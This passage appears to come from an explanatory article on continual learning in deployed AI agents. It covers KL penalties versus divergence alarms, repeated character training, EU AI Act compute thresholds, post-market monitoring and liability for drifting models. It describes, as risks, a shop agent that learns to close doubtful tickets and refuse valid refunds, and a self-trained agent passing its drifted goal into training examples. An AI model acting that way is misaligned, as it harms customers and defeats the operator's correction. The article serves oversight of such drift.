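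The KL penalty on distance from the original model barely helped. A similar penalty also did worst overall among the alternatives that Riché and colleagues compared with their adapters. A change that affects only a few situations can have little effect on an average over ordinary text. Suppose 5% of the shop's conversations involve a doubtful ticket, and training raises the rate of closing these tickets from 10% to 70%. The KL divergence of the new behaviour from the old is about 1.03 nats on those tickets, but only 0.05 averaged over all conversations. If training also raises the share of replies that open with a greeting from 50% to 95%, this harmless change adds about 0.49, so its penalty is almost ten times as large.

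A limit on distance is more useful as an alarm. The operator can measure how far each new version diverges from the last fully tested one on doubtful tickets and refund requests, where the goals affect the model's behavior, and hold back any version that moves too far. The operator has to compare against that tested version because a limit on each week's change would let small changes add up.

Another option is to repeat character training at regular intervals, so that each round restores values that ordinary updates have weakened. Cursor's five-hour cycle suggests that a company could fit in this step even if it updates its model often. It is only a partial repair, since brief safety training only partly restored the refusals of the self-trained models described earlier. If the current agent writes the character examples, it could pass on the goal that the training is supposed to displace.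 The original model, without the ticket instruction in its prompt, would be a safer author.

### What the law requires when a model keeps changing

Many AI rules treat a model as a finished product. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) explains why such rules work poorly for a model that keeps learning. Parts of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a rough measure of what the models can do. Learning after release makes that measure less reliable, and an audit before release can't show what a model will learn from its users.

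The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one pass over the shop's sixty reflections of 500 tokens each therefore takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, billions of times below the threshold. Even so little training could plausibly change what the agent pursues.

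The Act addresses learning systems in its rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The provider must repeat the conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification, but changes it planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs return as inputs and influence later behaviour. An ordinary customer-service agent probably isn't high-risk, and the high-risk rules apply later than those for general-purpose models, so an operator should check both the category and the current dates.

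Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that the code of practice under the EU AI Act calls for monitoring after a model reaches the market. They argue that continual learning makes this monitoring more important, because a model that was safe at release could later lose its safety training by accident or learn from poisoned data. They add that how well the monitoring works will depend on how companies implement continual learning. Wilf-Townsend points out that closely monitoring individual copies would also raise privacy concerns.

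Liability is also unsettled. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that trains a model not to discriminate, a software company that adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually makes it discriminate. The insurance agent caused the change but may have been unable to notice it, while the developer had the expertise but no longer controlled the model. It could be just as unclear who is liable if the shop's AI agent began refusing valid refunds after a training service updated it on the shop's logs. To find which update caused the refusals, the shop would need each week's dated weights, training data and test results.
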